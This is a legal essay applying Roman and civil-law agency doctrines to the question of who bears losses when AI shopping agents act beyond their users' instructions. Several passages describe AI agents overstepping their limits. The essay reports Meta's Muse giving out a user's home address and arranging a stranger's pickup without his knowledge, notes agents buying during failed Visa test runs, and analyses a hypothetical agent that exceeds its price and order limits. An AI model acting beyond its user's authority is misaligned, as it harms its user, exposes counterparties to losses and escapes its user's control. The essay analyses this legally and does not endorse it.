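# Roman and Civil Law Agency Doctrines Applied to Autonomous AI Agents

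## The agent that is not a person

Agency law determines when one person's acts count as another's. A shop assistant sells the owner's goods, a broker negotiates for a buyer, and a ship's captain orders repairs in a foreign port. In each case the law has to settle whether the deal binds the person in the background, and who pays if the go-between departs from instructions. These rules developed for human go-betweens, but software now does some of the same work. An *AI agent* is software that pursues a user's goal over several steps and acts on outside systems, such as shops and payment services, without the user approving each step. The name implies nothing about legal status, since a legal agent is always a person and the law does not recognize an AI agent as one.

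Roman law had a similar problem, because masters let slaves run shops and ships although slaves had no standing in court. Modern civil law, the law of continental Europe and many other countries, based its rules about acting for another partly on the Roman solutions. Several scholars have revisited both bodies of law with software in mind.

### What AI agents do for their users

One consumer example is Muse, which Meta released in September 2026. It can take a shopper from browsing to payment, as Sataua reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the technology site The Next Web, Muse passed 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks. Roughly a quarter of them shop through it, and the average order is about $200.

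Muse can also sell goods for its users. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day Muse had made a deal with a buyer, given out Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this, according to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*.

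OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States, gives the agent less discretion. The wallet replaces the user's card details with a payment token, and the agent finds the goods and prepares the purchase. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user then reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase needs a security check, although some press coverage presents the wallet as a way for agents to pay within limits that the customer sets. The difference matters legally because a user who approves each purchase has agreed to it in person, so most of the hard questions about agency do not arise. They will arise if users stop approving each purchase,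 as OpenAI expects. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), the company anticipates that users will delegate purchases within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. Walmart planned a similar option for November with its Agent Profiles, which let a customer either cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200 or approve every order, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

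The volume of purchases by AI agents is still small. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, notes that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, whereas it processed $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same days a year earlier. But the agents' errors are frequent enough to be of legal interest. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. 凤凰网 adds that the model still decided to buy in 54% of the failed runs, which comes to about 23% of all runs. The test stopped before any real payment.

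### User, agent and counterparty

A purchase of this sort involves three parties. The *user* is the person or firm for whom the AI agent acts. The *counterparty* is the person or firm that deals with the agent, such as the shop, the airline or the buyer on Robb's doorstep. The *provider* is the firm that builds or runs the software and supplies it to the user. The provider usually takes no part in the deal, but it is a potential defendant if someone decides to sue.

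The structure contains two legal relations. The one between user and agent concerns what the agent may do, and the one between user and counterparties concerns what binds the user to them. Where a human being acts for another (the *principal*), civil lawyers call the contract that governs the first relation *mandate* and the power to bind the principal to counterparties *authority*. The two can differ in scope. Suppose a restaurant owner privately tells her manager to buy no wine above €30 a bottle, and the manager orders at €40 from a merchant who does not know the rule. The manager has broken his instructions, but the merchant may still be able to hold the owner to the order, because she gave the manager a job whose holders ordinarily buy wine.

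An agent has *apparent authority* to bind a principal when the counterparty reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the principal caused that belief. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a guide to US law for firms that offer shopping agents, expect courts to be particularly interested in this idea. A counterparty may not know what the user told the software and has to rely on what the software does.

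The incident with Robb's keyboard involves both relations. When *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described it, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorization Robb had already given. That question concerns the inward relation. The buyer could not have answered it and had little reason to try, since the messages came from Robb's own account.

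A hypothetical case can be used to compare the doctrines. Anna runs a café. She gives an AI agent an account with €5,000 in it and tells it to buy coffee beans at no more than €20 a kilo and no more than €2,000 an order. The agent orders 375 kg from Bruno at €24 a kilo, for a total of €9,000. Bruno does not know that the agent has any limits.

The order exceeds the permitted price by €4 a kilo, and its €9,000 total is four and a half times the permitted €2,000 and €4,000 more than the account holds. The price and order limits are instructions, whereas the €5,000 in the account is simply the money the agent can reach, and Anna has told nobody that it is the most she will ever owe. Most of the excess over the order limit comes from quantity. At €20 a kilo the same beans would have cost €7,500, so the higher price explains only €1,500 of the €7,000 excess. Anna's loss would be less than €9,000,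 since she would have the coffee, though far more of it than she meant to buy.

It also matters that Bruno doesn't know Anna's limits, which exist only in what she told her agent. Walmart can know a buyer's spending cap because it offers the caps itself.

### Legal personality

*Legal personality* is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Human beings and companies have it today. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and go bankrupt. AI systems do not have legal personality under US law. An AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability, and courts cannot impose damages on software, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which relays an analysis by the firm Gamma Law. Heine and Quintavalla (2023) start from the same position when discussing European law in *Bridging the accountability gap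 of artificial intelligence*. So far, giving AI systems some legal status has only been proposed.

The agent cannot owe anything, so it does not owe Bruno €9,000, whatever it agreed to. The €5,000 it can use still belongs to Anna. Neither Anna nor Bruno can sue the agent, and this matters because ordinary agency law treats the go-between as another person who can be made to pay. If Anna had employed a human broker, she could have claimed against him for ignoring her limits. If a court had decided that the order did not bind her, Bruno could in many legal systems have claimed against the broker for acting without authority. Neither claim is available against software, so Anna, Bruno or the provider must bear the loss.

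Damages also deter. A broker who may have to pay them himself has a reason to read his instructions carefully, but software has no money to lose. A judgment against Anna or the provider might still lead one of them to tighten the agent's settings, so damages can deter indirectly. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, however, argue in an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that the technical infrastructure around AI agents already constrains them in ways arguably stronger than the legal discipline of human agents. That may well be true of a hard limit, such as a card that declines any payment above €2,000. Such a limit helps less with the errors in Visa's test, where the agents were free to buy and chose badly, and it does not compensate Bruno afterwards.

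A contract can exist even though the software is not a legal person. Stern and Greenwood regard it as well settled in the United States that AI agents can form contracts on behalf of their users under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute. A contract needs two persons, and Anna and Bruno meet that requirement, but there must still be a legal reason to treat the software's order as Anna's. Agency law does not supply one without adjustment because, as The Regulatory Review points out, most rules on delegation presume that both parties are legally recognised actors. Stern and Greenwood suggest getting around this by treating the provider as the user's legal agent, as some providers' terms of service already do. Other providers may prefer to avoid this because US law holds agents to a demanding duty of loyalty.

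### Three questions about one purchase

If Anna and Bruno have a contract, Bruno can demand €9,000 and Anna can demand 375 kg of beans. Otherwise, neither owes the other performance.

*Who bears the loss if the agent exceeded its instructions?* Deciding whether there is a binding contract does not settle this. If the contract binds Anna, she may still have a claim against the provider, for instance if it sold her software that was supposed to respect spending limits. If there is no contract, Bruno may already have shipped the beans or turned away another buyer, and somebody has to bear that loss. Firms have begun to set their own rules, which differ. The retailer Best Buy disclaims responsibility in its terms for the errors of digital agents, American Express plans to protect customers against mistaken charges by registered agents in eligible transactions, and JPMorgan Chase forbids outside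 agents from acting for its customers, 凤凰网 reports.

*Who pays for harm to outsiders?* The law of civil wrongs, which common lawyers call tort and civil lawyers call delict, decides this. An outsider is someone who made no deal with the agent. The café case has no outsider, but it would have one if the agent, while looking for beans, crashed another supplier's website by sending it too many requests. Anna's instructions and Bruno's invoice would not affect what that supplier could recover.

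Scholars disagree about how well existing law handles these questions. Heine and Quintavalla describe an "accountability gap", meaning a missing link between a legal rule and a responsible decision or action. They argue that judges can close small gaps by interpreting existing law, but that autonomous software opens larger ones that call for new doctrine. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven objects to the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements, and that the distinctive problems are confined to complex systems and systems whose benefits go to third parties. For a purchase like Anna's, "gap" seems too strong a word. Anna, Bruno and the provider are all easy to find, and any of them could be made to pay, so the difficulty is choosing among them and justifying the choice.

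### Civil law, common law and Rome

The available reasons depend on the legal system. *Civil law* systems, found in continental Europe, Latin America and much of East Asia, set out private law in a systematic code, such as the French code of 1804 or the German code of 1900. A judge starts from an article of the code. *Common law* systems developed in England and spread to the United States and much of the Commonwealth. Their judges built up private law case by case, and the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. The contrast has weakened, since common-law countries legislate a great deal and civil-law judges pay close attention to earlier rulings. Roman law is the historical source of civil law. In 533 the emperor Justinian issued the Digest, a compilation of extracts from the Roman jurists. Teachers at Bologna revived its study around 1100, and the drafters of the modern codes drew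 on the scholarship that followed. English law borrowed much less from Rome.

Writers on AI who draw on Roman law have focused on the law of slavery. Slaves were human beings held by force. The law counted them as property, and their masters could beat and sell them. Some writers object on moral grounds to any comparison with software. Those who make the comparison limit it to a narrow point, that Roman law had to regulate trade conducted by decision-makers who lacked legal personality.

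In Heine and Quintavalla's account, Rome's military successes in the Mediterranean sharply increased the number of slaves, and from the second century BC onwards heads of households increasingly left business to them, including negotiating contracts. Under the old law of the Roman citizens, the *ius civile*, an agreement bound only those who made it. A master could therefore profit from his slave's dealings without being liable to suppliers or customers, who could not sue the slave either. If the slave committed a wrong, however, the master had to pay or hand over the slave, a rule lawyers call *noxal liability*. Contracts and wrongs thus had opposite results for the same master, which is one good reason to keep the two questions apart.

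Under the *ius civile*, Bruno would have had no claim against Anna or her agent. Roman traders in his position grew reluctant to deal with other people's slaves, which eventually hurt the masters too. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, responded by gradually creating new actions against the master. Some made him liable without limit, while others confined his liability, chiefly to the *peculium*, a fund he let the slave manage.

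Heine and Quintavalla use Rome to show the structure of the problem, not as a blueprint. A master could not foresee or supervise everything his slave did, and a user is in much the same position towards an AI agent. Heine and Quintavalla note that slaves could think and feel and could do far more than an AI system can, although the gap in abilities has narrowed since 2023. They concede that the slave's humanity may affect the details of incentives, but think it matters less to the structure of the problem. It matters more than they allow, because a slave could fear punishment and hope for freedom, which gave his master means of steering him that no user has over software. A Roman rule that depended on the slave's own motives is therefore a doubtful model for AI agents. A rule that depended only on the master's conduct, such as giving the slave a post or issuing an order, is much more likely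 to carry over.

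## Appointment and order in Roman law

Under the old civil law, a Roman slave could make his master richer by contract but not poorer. According to *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018), any property or right the slave acquired went immediately and automatically to the master, but whatever the slave promised in return created only a *natural debt*, which no court would enforce.

Tablets from the archive of the Sulpicii, a finance firm in Puteoli, record a loan from the 30s AD. Novius Eunus, a grain dealer, borrowed 10,000 sesterces from the slave Hesicus, whose master was away, and promised Hesicus that he would repay the money. The right to repayment belonged to the master. If Hesicus had been the borrower, the lender could not have sued anyone under the old law alone.

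Eunus made his promise by *stipulation*, a formal contract in which one party asks "Do you promise?" and the other answers. The jurists held that nobody could stipulate for another person. Most of the evidence is in the Digest, which Scott (1932) translated in *The Digest or Pandects*. There Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, explains that obligations exist so that people can acquire what they have an interest in, and nobody has an interest in what a stranger receives (45.1.38.17 in Scott's numbering). Suppose Titius makes Seius promise to pay Maevius. If Seius doesn't pay, Titius can't sue because he has lost nothing, and Maevius can't sue because he took no part in the exchange. Titius could get round the rule by adding a penalty payable to himself, or by showing that he had something at stake, for instance because Maevius was his creditor and might otherwise sell the land Titius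 had mortgaged to him.

Ulpian writes that no one can stipulate for another person, except a slave for his master or a son for his father. A slave was therefore more useful than a free agent for acquiring rights at a distance, but not for taking on debts.

Scholars disagree about how far the rule went. Since the nineteenth century, many have read such passages as traces of a general ban on acting for others in early Roman law. According to *Primitive prohibition of direct representation in Roman law scholarship* (2017), modern scholars have abandoned many of the assumptions behind that theory and read the passages much more narrowly. The dispute matters more for free agents than for slaves, because the supplier who dealt with a slave needed the praetor's help on either view.

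In the café case, Anna could have enforced a stipulated promise to deliver the beans, even though Bruno had no claim for the price. Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, discusses a very similar case in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (Society for Computers and Law, 2008). He asks whether sellers can claim the inflated price from the principal when a programming error makes a software agent vastly overpay, or whether they should have noticed that something was wrong. Katz then turns to the slave's fund, the peculium, but the Roman remedies with no cap on liability bear more directly on his question.

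### Three actions for the whole debt

The praetors introduced these remedies in the middle or late Republic, in an order that historians still dispute. Gaius, a law teacher of the second century AD, explains them in his textbook, which Poste (1904) translated in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. The *actio exercitoria* was available against a person who had put someone in charge of a ship, and the *actio institoria* against a person who had put someone in charge of a shop or another business. Both depended on an appointment, or *praepositio*. The *actio quod iussu* depended on an order, or *iussum*, by which a master authorized a transaction with his slave.

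Gaius explains that a master is liable for a contract his slave makes on his order because the other party relies more on the master's credit than on the slave's. He extends the same reasoning to ships and shops. Other actions reached only the slave's fund or the benefit the master had received, and Gaius thought nobody entitled to the whole debt would be foolish enough to use them.

The plaintiff was the counterparty. Pelloso reduces the trial to two questions: whether the go-between owed the plaintiff a debt, even if only a natural one, and whether he had incurred it under the defendant's appointment or order. If both answers were yes, the defendant owed the full amount, even if the slave had run up heavy losses within the terms of the appointment.

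Paul, another jurist in the Digest, points out that the praetor's edict added an action without taking any away. A customer of a free shipmaster could therefore sue either the shipmaster or the person who had appointed him, but not both. The customer had no such choice if the shipmaster was a slave, and an AI agent resembles the slave in this respect.

The defendant was whoever had appointed the shipmaster or manager, who could be his own slave, somebody else's slave or a free man. For ships this was the *exercitor*, the operator who took the receipts, even if he only rented the vessel. Paul holds that an operator who hires another man's slave to command his ship is liable even to the slave's owner if the owner does business with the ship.

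This detail matters for software because Anna subscribes to her agent rather than owning it. The provider is roughly like an owner who hires out a slave. Heine and Quintavalla, who apply the idea of appointment to AI, discuss the liability of the AI's owner. Under the Roman rule, liability would fall on Anna, since she gave the agent its job.

### Ships and their lenders

A shipmaster was the person to whom the operator entrusted the whole vessel. Ulpian, in Scott's translation, explains that a shipmaster's customers needed more protection than a shop manager's because people can look into a shop manager's standing before they contract with him, while a merchant in a foreign port often has neither the time nor the opportunity to investigate a shipmaster. The shipmaster's age and status made no difference to the operator's liability, because the operator was to blame for a bad choice. Contracts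 with ordinary sailors did not bind the operator, because he had not invited anyone to deal with them.

The operator was liable only for contracts within the terms of the shipmaster's appointment. If the shipmaster was appointed only to collect freight charges but hired out the ship, the customer had no action against the operator. The same was true if the shipmaster could hire out the ship only for vegetables or hemp but hired it out for marble. Ulpian states the general principle in Digest 14.1.1.12 that the appointment sets terms for the contracting parties to observe. He adds that some ships suit cargo and others passengers, and that many operators trade only in certain waters. A merchant could find out some of this by looking at the ship, but not who was allowed to collect the freight.

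In Digest 14.1.1.5, Ulpian decides that a ban on substitutes does not protect the operator in the same way. The earlier jurist Julian had held an operator liable for the contracts of a substitute whom the shipmaster had appointed without the operator's knowledge. Ulpian agrees, since otherwise the people who dealt with the ship would be deceived. He holds the operator liable even if the operator had forbidden all substitutes, or Titius in particular, and the shipmaster appointed Titius anyway. The welfare of those who use ships requires this, because they see Titius in command and have no way to learn about the ban.

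Software can also delegate to other software. SCL's article mentions bid-sniping services, which place last-moment bids on eBay through eBay's own automatic bidder. If Anna's agent passed the bean order to a second agent against her settings, she would still be liable under Ulpian's reasoning to a seller who could not tell that she had forbidden it. But Ulpian says that the public interest makes this result easier to accept for ships than for other businesses. This special argument about ships is weaker for an online purchase than it first appears, because Bruno was not in a foreign harbour and could have written to Anna and had an answer the same day.

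The jurists asked more of people who lent a shipmaster money than of those who sold him equipment, because money, unlike a sail, may not be meant for the ship. In Digest 14.1.7 Africanus considers Stichus, a shipmaster who borrowed money and said that he needed it for repairs. The lender did not have to prove that Stichus had spent the money on the ship, since that would have forced him to supervise the repairs himself. But he had to show that the ship needed repairs when he made the loan and that he knew this. If he lent much more than the repairs required, he could not recover the full sum from the operator. Africanus also asks whether the shipmaster could have used the loan where he received it, since a creditor who lent money for a sail on an island where none were sold had not taken the care that the law expected.

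The jurist Ofilius held the operator liable if a shipmaster borrowed for repairs and only later decided to keep the money. If the shipmaster had meant to cheat from the start and had never said that the loan was for the ship, the lender bore the loss. The part of this test that depends on when someone changed his mind is hard to apply to software, but a court could check an AI agent's messages to see what it told the lender. Ulpian adds that if the shipmaster was deceitful about the price of things he bought, the operator bears the loss, not the creditor.

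### Shops and the notice outside

The *institor*, or business manager, did not need a shop. The jurists applied the word to muleteers, travelling clothes-sellers and people appointed to lend money, buy grain or superintend a building. The closest Roman parallel to Anna's agent is a slave whom a shopkeeper sent to a distant place to buy goods and send them back. Ulpian reports that the jurist Labeo counted such a slave as a manager.

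Here too the plaintiff had to show that the contract belonged to the business for which the defendant had appointed the manager. A master who appointed a slave to buy goods was liable to those who sold goods to the slave, but not to those who bought from him. In Ulpian's view, a loan to a manager appointed to buy goods bound the master unless he had forbidden the manager to borrow. Africanus extended the lender's duty of care to shops, so the lender had to know that the business needed the purchase he was financing.

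A case from Arles shows how much the terms of an appointment could matter. A man had put his slave in charge of an oil business there and had also authorized him to borrow money. A lender who believed his loan was for the oil business sued on that basis but could not prove it. Julian nevertheless allowed him an action by analogy, because the master had authorized borrowing itself.

A master could exclude liability by posting a notice that forbade dealing with the person in the shop. Under Digest 14.3.11, the notice had to be in a conspicuous place in front of the shop, in plain letters that could be read from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the locality. If it met these requirements, a customer who said that he couldn't read or hadn't noticed it would lose.

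The notice also had to stay up. A customer could sue if he contracted before it appeared, if the master had hidden it, if a third person had removed it, or if age or rain had made it disappear. If the manager himself took it down to deceive customers, his act counted against the master, unless the customer was party to the fraud. The master thus bore the risk that his warning failed to reach the public, whatever the reason. Because the rule applied even when no one intended the notice to disappear, it can carry over to software. If Anna's agent was supposed to show sellers its spending limits, and an update or a formatting error removed them from its messages, she would be in the same position as a master whose notice had washed off in the rain.

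Ulpian says that a slave under a complete ban on business became a caretaker and could not sell even the cheapest article in the shop. Masters could also exclude one customer or a whole class of traders, or allow business only with certain people. But if a master kept changing whom he excluded, everybody could sue him, because people who make contracts should not be deceived.

If a master had privately warned someone not to lend to his manager and that person lent anyway, the jurist Proculus allowed the master to raise the warning as a defence against the lender. The master still had to pay to the extent that the loan had enriched him.

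### The order

The third action covered dealings that the master had authorized, even if he had not appointed the slave to a role. Ulpian opens Digest 15.4, the title on this action, by saying that a person who contracts on the master's order contracts, to some extent, with the master. The plaintiff had to prove the order and show that the contract fell within it.

Heine and Quintavalla describe the order as more formal than the appointment, saying that a master could give it only before witnesses, by letter, on oath or through a messenger. Ulpian's list is looser and, in Scott's translation, includes orders given verbally. An order could concern one contract or be general, as in Ulpian's example, "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk". It could therefore be as wide as an appointment. A mandate from the master to contract with the slave also counted as an order,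 as did the master's signature on the slave's written contract. Standing surety for the slave did not, since a surety intervenes as an outsider.

The Puteoli tablets supply an example. Hesicus, the slave who had lent to the grain dealer, took over the lease of the warehouse space that held the dealer's wheat, which secured the debt. The other party to the lease was also a slave, Diognetus, and an order from his master supported the transaction, although scholars disagree about the order's exact function.

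A master could withdraw the order until the slave had incurred the debt. If he had given no order, he could still ratify the contract afterwards, and Ulpian says that doing so made him liable to this action. Someone who authorized a contract with another man's slave did not become liable to this action by later buying the slave.

The most useful text for Anna is Digest 15.4.3, in which a master authorized a loan to his slave at six per cent interest. Ulpian holds the master liable for the amount he had authorized, and adds that the slave could not pledge the master's land without his consent. A limit in an order therefore limited the master's liability. It is less clear who had to hear the order. Pelloso notes that it could go to either the slave or the prospective counterparty, and cites scholars on both sides. In Ulpian's example the order is addressed to the counterparty. Gaius's reason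 also fits that reading, since a lender who never heard of the order could hardly have relied on the master's credit because of it.

### What Anna would owe

Anna's instructions look more like an appointment than an order for one purchase. She gave the agent an account and a limit of €2,000 per order, which implies more than one order. The agent's job was to buy beans, so Bruno could sue as someone who had sold goods to a manager appointed to buy them. If he won, he would recover the full €9,000, even though the account held only €5,000, because this action had no cap.

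Anna's best argument is that her limits were part of the appointment. A ship operator who allowed only hemp was not liable on a contract to carry marble, and Ulpian does not say that the merchant had to know of the restriction. In the passage on shop notices, he also says that any condition on the appointment should count, including the terms on which the master wanted business done. On that reading, the agent was appointed only to buy beans at €20 or less in orders of up to €2,000, and Bruno's sale was outside that appointment.

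Bruno has the better argument, though the texts do not settle the point. The restrictions on ships concerned the kind of business, and selling beans to a bean buyer is the right kind. When the public can see a manager at work, Ulpian wants people to be able to learn of any restrictions on him. He refuses to let an operator rely on a secret ban on substitutes, and he lets customers sue a master who has confused them by repeatedly changing his prohibitions. An undisclosed price limit in Anna's software would deceive Bruno in much the same way. Ulpian also makes the operator bear the loss when a shipmaster lies about prices, which suggests that Anna should bear the loss here.

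Heine and Quintavalla would limit the owner's liability to the tasks the AI is supposed to perform within the owner's business, and might shift the rest to the producer or programmer. That works well if a bean-buying agent books a holiday, but it does not decide the café case, because one can describe the agent's task with or without the price limit. The Roman texts on notices are more helpful here, since under them the outcome depends on what Bruno could have known. Modern law develops the same concern as apparent authority.

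Anna could also argue from the quantity, since 375 kg may be a lot for one café, and Africanus would not let a lender recover all of a loan that far exceeded what the ship needed. He was writing about money, which a borrower can use for anything, whereas Bruno supplied the goods the agent had the job of buying. Still, if Bruno knew that his customer was one small café, a court that followed Africanus's reasoning might allow him the price of a plausible quantity and refuse the rest. If he knew nothing about her business, the argument fails. The price of €24 a kilo would help Anna only if it was so far above the market price that any seller would have questioned it.

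The result changes if Anna appoints nobody and instead writes to Bruno: "Sell my agent 100 kg at €20." That is an order for one purchase, and under the *actio quod iussu* she owes at most €2,000. If the agent then orders 375 kg at €24, Bruno cannot use her letter to claim €9,000, since he has read the limits himself. Whether he can claim even €2,000 is uncertain. The master in the six per cent case was liable up to the authorized rate, but a loan at eight per cent includes a loan at six, whereas a sale of 375 kg does not include a sale of 100 kg at a lower price. The jurists disagreed about a related problem between principal and agent. *Excess of Mandate and the Alleged Strictness of the Sabinians* (Kacprzak, 2017) recounts that the Sabinian school, opposed by the rival Proculians, refused any refund to an agent who had paid more than the set price, even if he offered the goods at that price.

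Anna could also become liable by ratifying the purchase afterwards. If she wrote to Bruno that she accepted the 375 kg, she would owe €9,000 however narrow her original order had been. Ulpian does not say whether staying silent, or opening the sacks and using the coffee, would also count as ratification.

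## Peculium and limited liability

A supplier who could prove neither an appointment nor an order still had a claim, though usually a smaller one. In AD 222 Callistus, who had made a contract with a slave, asked the emperor Alexander Severus what he could recover from the slave's owner. The owner argued that he owed no more than the *peculium*, the working capital in the slave's hands, and Callistus wanted the rest of his money. Zwalve, in *Callistus's Case*, reads this as a question about limited liability, meaning that creditors can reach only one pool of the owner's assets, in this case the *peculium*.

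### A fund inside the master's property

Tubero, a jurist of the first century BC, gave the standard definition of a peculium. In Scott's translation of Digest 15.1.5.4, it is what a slave keeps separate from his master's accounts, with the master's permission, less anything the slave owes him. A peculium could include land, debts owed by customers and even other slaves, who might have funds of their own, although the word suggested a small sum.

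Pomponius, a jurist of the second century AD, says that a slave cannot create a peculium by keeping separate books, because the accounts that matter are the master's. The master could not create one by a bookkeeping entry alone either. Property he wanted to add became part of the peculium only when he delivered it, or treated it as delivered if the slave already had it. If he wrote in his accounts that he owed the slave money, but had never borrowed any and had no other reason to owe it, the entry created no debt.

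Permission could be tacit. Ulpian thinks it enough that the master has not taken the peculium away, and he expects the master to know its contents only in general terms. Pomponius even includes things the slave acquired without the master's knowledge, if the master would have agreed. Anything the slave stole from the master was excluded from the peculium.

The peculium still belonged entirely to the master, who could enlarge, reduce or abolish it. He had to deliver property to add it to the peculium, but according to Paul, the slave's possessions ceased to be peculium as soon as the master showed that he no longer wanted them to be.

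A slave could dispose of what was in his peculium only if the master had expressly granted him *free administration*. Paul interprets this grant as general permission for whatever the master would have allowed if the slave had asked about each transaction. The grant lapsed if the slave ran away. A creditor of the slave could sue without proving free administration, because it concerned transfers out of the peculium and not the master's liability for debts.

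### Valuing the fund

The creditor's remedy was the *actio de peculio*, which was available even if the master had forbidden people to deal with the slave. Paul considers a shop notice that reads "I forbid any business to be transacted with my slave Januarius" and holds that it protects the master from the action based on appointment, but not from the *actio de peculio*. Anna would therefore be protected by the cap, but not by her limits on price and order size, even if Bruno knew of them.

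Some debts fell outside the action. For example, the master owed nothing if the slave guaranteed a stranger's debt as a favour rather than in managing the fund.

Once the creditor had established the debt, the judge valued the peculium as it stood at judgment, so the creditor bore the risk of it shrinking during the trial and benefited if it grew. The first-century AD jurists Proculus and Pegasus allowed a creditor to sue while the fund was empty, as long as it contained something by the end of the case. The judge counted the goods and money in the fund and any debts owed to it by outsiders or the master. The master did not have to pay the face value of the outsiders' debts, since collecting them cost money and might fail. He could assign those claims to the creditor instead.

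The judge then deducted from the peculium what the slave owed the master, other members of the household, and anyone under the master's guardianship. Ulpian justified this on the ground that the master would have been the first to sue. This is a fiction, because a master could not sue his own slave, but it matches the rule among outside creditors, where the first to obtain judgment was paid first. The master could deduct loans, unpaid accounts, and bills he had paid for the slave. If the slave had stolen from him, he could deduct the loss but not the penalty a thief would normally owe. A creditor who recovered only part of his debt could sue again if the peculium later grew.

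In the café case, the agent takes the place of the slave, and the €5,000 account serves as its peculium. If Anna once paid a €1,000 bill for the fund from her own pocket, the fund owes her €1,000, and Bruno recovers €4,000 of his €9,000.

That figure assumes that the fund contains no usable beans. If the 375 kg belonged to the fund and were still worth €7,500, the net fund would be €11,500 and Bruno would recover everything. The cap protects Anna only when the beans in the fund are worth less than €5,000, or about €13 a kilo. Bruno might also be able to take the beans back, because Ulpian says that a seller remains the owner of his goods until he has received the price, a surety or some other satisfaction.

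In Digest 15.1.37.1, Julian discusses a price limit very like Anna's. A master lets his slave buy another slave for eight gold coins. The slave agrees to pay ten, writes to his master that the price was eight, and pays the seller ten out of the master's money. Julian allows the master to reclaim the two extra coins, but the seller can then claim those two from the peculium. The seller therefore bears the loss only if the peculium is too small to cover it. On Julian's approach, the seller could claim the €1,500 excess from the €5,000 but not from Anna's other money.

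### Draining the fund

A master could abolish the peculium at will, and so could use this power to escape his slave's creditors. The praetor therefore counted as part of the fund whatever the master had removed in bad faith. Ulpian counts it as bad faith when a master takes the peculium away, transfers it to someone else because he expects a lawsuit, or lets the slave entangle the fund's affairs to the creditors' detriment. Paying another genuine creditor was not bad faith, since creditors were allowed to gain an advantage by acting sooner than others.

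If Anna heard that Bruno was about to sue and moved €3,000 to her savings, the judge would add it back and Bruno would still get €4,000. If she instead used the €3,000 to pay the fund's electricity supplier, only €2,000 would remain, and after her deduction Bruno would get €1,000. A master who had already made good what he had removed did not have to do so again for the next creditor. If the slave died, was sold or was freed, creditors still had a year to sue the former master.

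### Benefits the master received

A master could not rely on the cap to keep what he had gained. Under the *actio de in rem verso*, he was liable to the extent that the slave had used what he received for the master's affairs. In the simplest example in the Digest, the slave buys wheat on credit and feeds it to the master's household. Ulpian's general test is whether a free agent who had spent the same money, with or without instructions, could have claimed it back from his principal.

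Stucco therefore did not count as a benefit to the master. If a slave spent borrowed money on decorating the house for pleasure, the master only had to let the lender remove the decorations, because he should not have to pay for something he would not have done himself. Perfume counted if the master had agreed to the purchase. The benefit did not have to last. Grain the slave bought for the household and put in the master's granary counted even if it later rotted or burned, and so did a repair to a building that then collapsed.

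The jurist Alfenus combined this action with the *actio de peculio* in a case about oxen. A master leased land to his slave and gave him oxen, which proved unsuitable. On the master's instructions, the slave sold them and bought others, but he ran out of money before paying for the new ones. Alfenus found nothing in the peculium after deducting what the slave owed his master. The new oxen had benefited the master, but he had already contributed the price of the old ones, so he owed the seller only the difference. If the old oxen had fetched 80 and the new ones were worth 100, the seller would have received 20.

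In the café case, suppose Anna has served €3,000 worth of the beans to her customers and the rest have spoiled. Bruno recovers €4,000 from the fund and €3,000 for the benefit, or €7,000 in all. One passage in Ulpian suggests deducting Anna's €1,000 from the benefit instead, which would leave €2,000 for the benefit and the whole €5,000 from the fund. Bruno recovers the same total either way, provided Anna deducts the debt only once.

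The result could change depending on whether Anna needed the beans and where the other 250 kg spoiled. The €3,000 is the contract price of 125 kg at €24. Pomponius made the master pay the full price of necessary goods but only the true value of unnecessary ones, so if Anna did not need these beans and they were worth €20 a kilo, the benefit would be €2,500. The €7,000 is safest if the spoiled beans never reached her premises. If they had reached her storeroom, Bruno could cite the rotten grain in the granary and claim for them too. She could reply that the grain was for feeding a household, whereas nobody running one small café would have bought so much coffee.

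### Sharing the trading stock

Deducting his own claims first gave the master a large advantage over people who had supplied the slave on credit. He lost this advantage under the *actio tributoria* if he knew the slave was trading with goods from the peculium. In Digest 14.4, again in Scott's translation, Ulpian equates knowledge with toleration, so it was enough that the master knew about the trade and did not object, even if he did not want it. He then had to share the trading stock with the trade's creditors in proportion to what each was owed. His own claim counted in full in this division, whatever its origin.

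The stock consisted of the goods, the money from selling them and the tools of the shop. It did not include silver that the slave had acquired in other ways. When a slave had one shop in the Bucinum, a district of Rome, and another across the Tiber, Ulpian treated the two shops' creditors separately so that neither group would be paid out of the other's goods.

The master distributed the goods himself, unless he preferred to surrender them and have the praetor appoint an arbiter. A creditor could sue only if the master had knowingly distributed too little. Julian gives an example in which the goods are worth 30 gold coins, the master has lent 15 and two other creditors have lent 30 between them. If the master takes his 15 first, he leaves 15 for the others, but he should have taken 10 and left 20.

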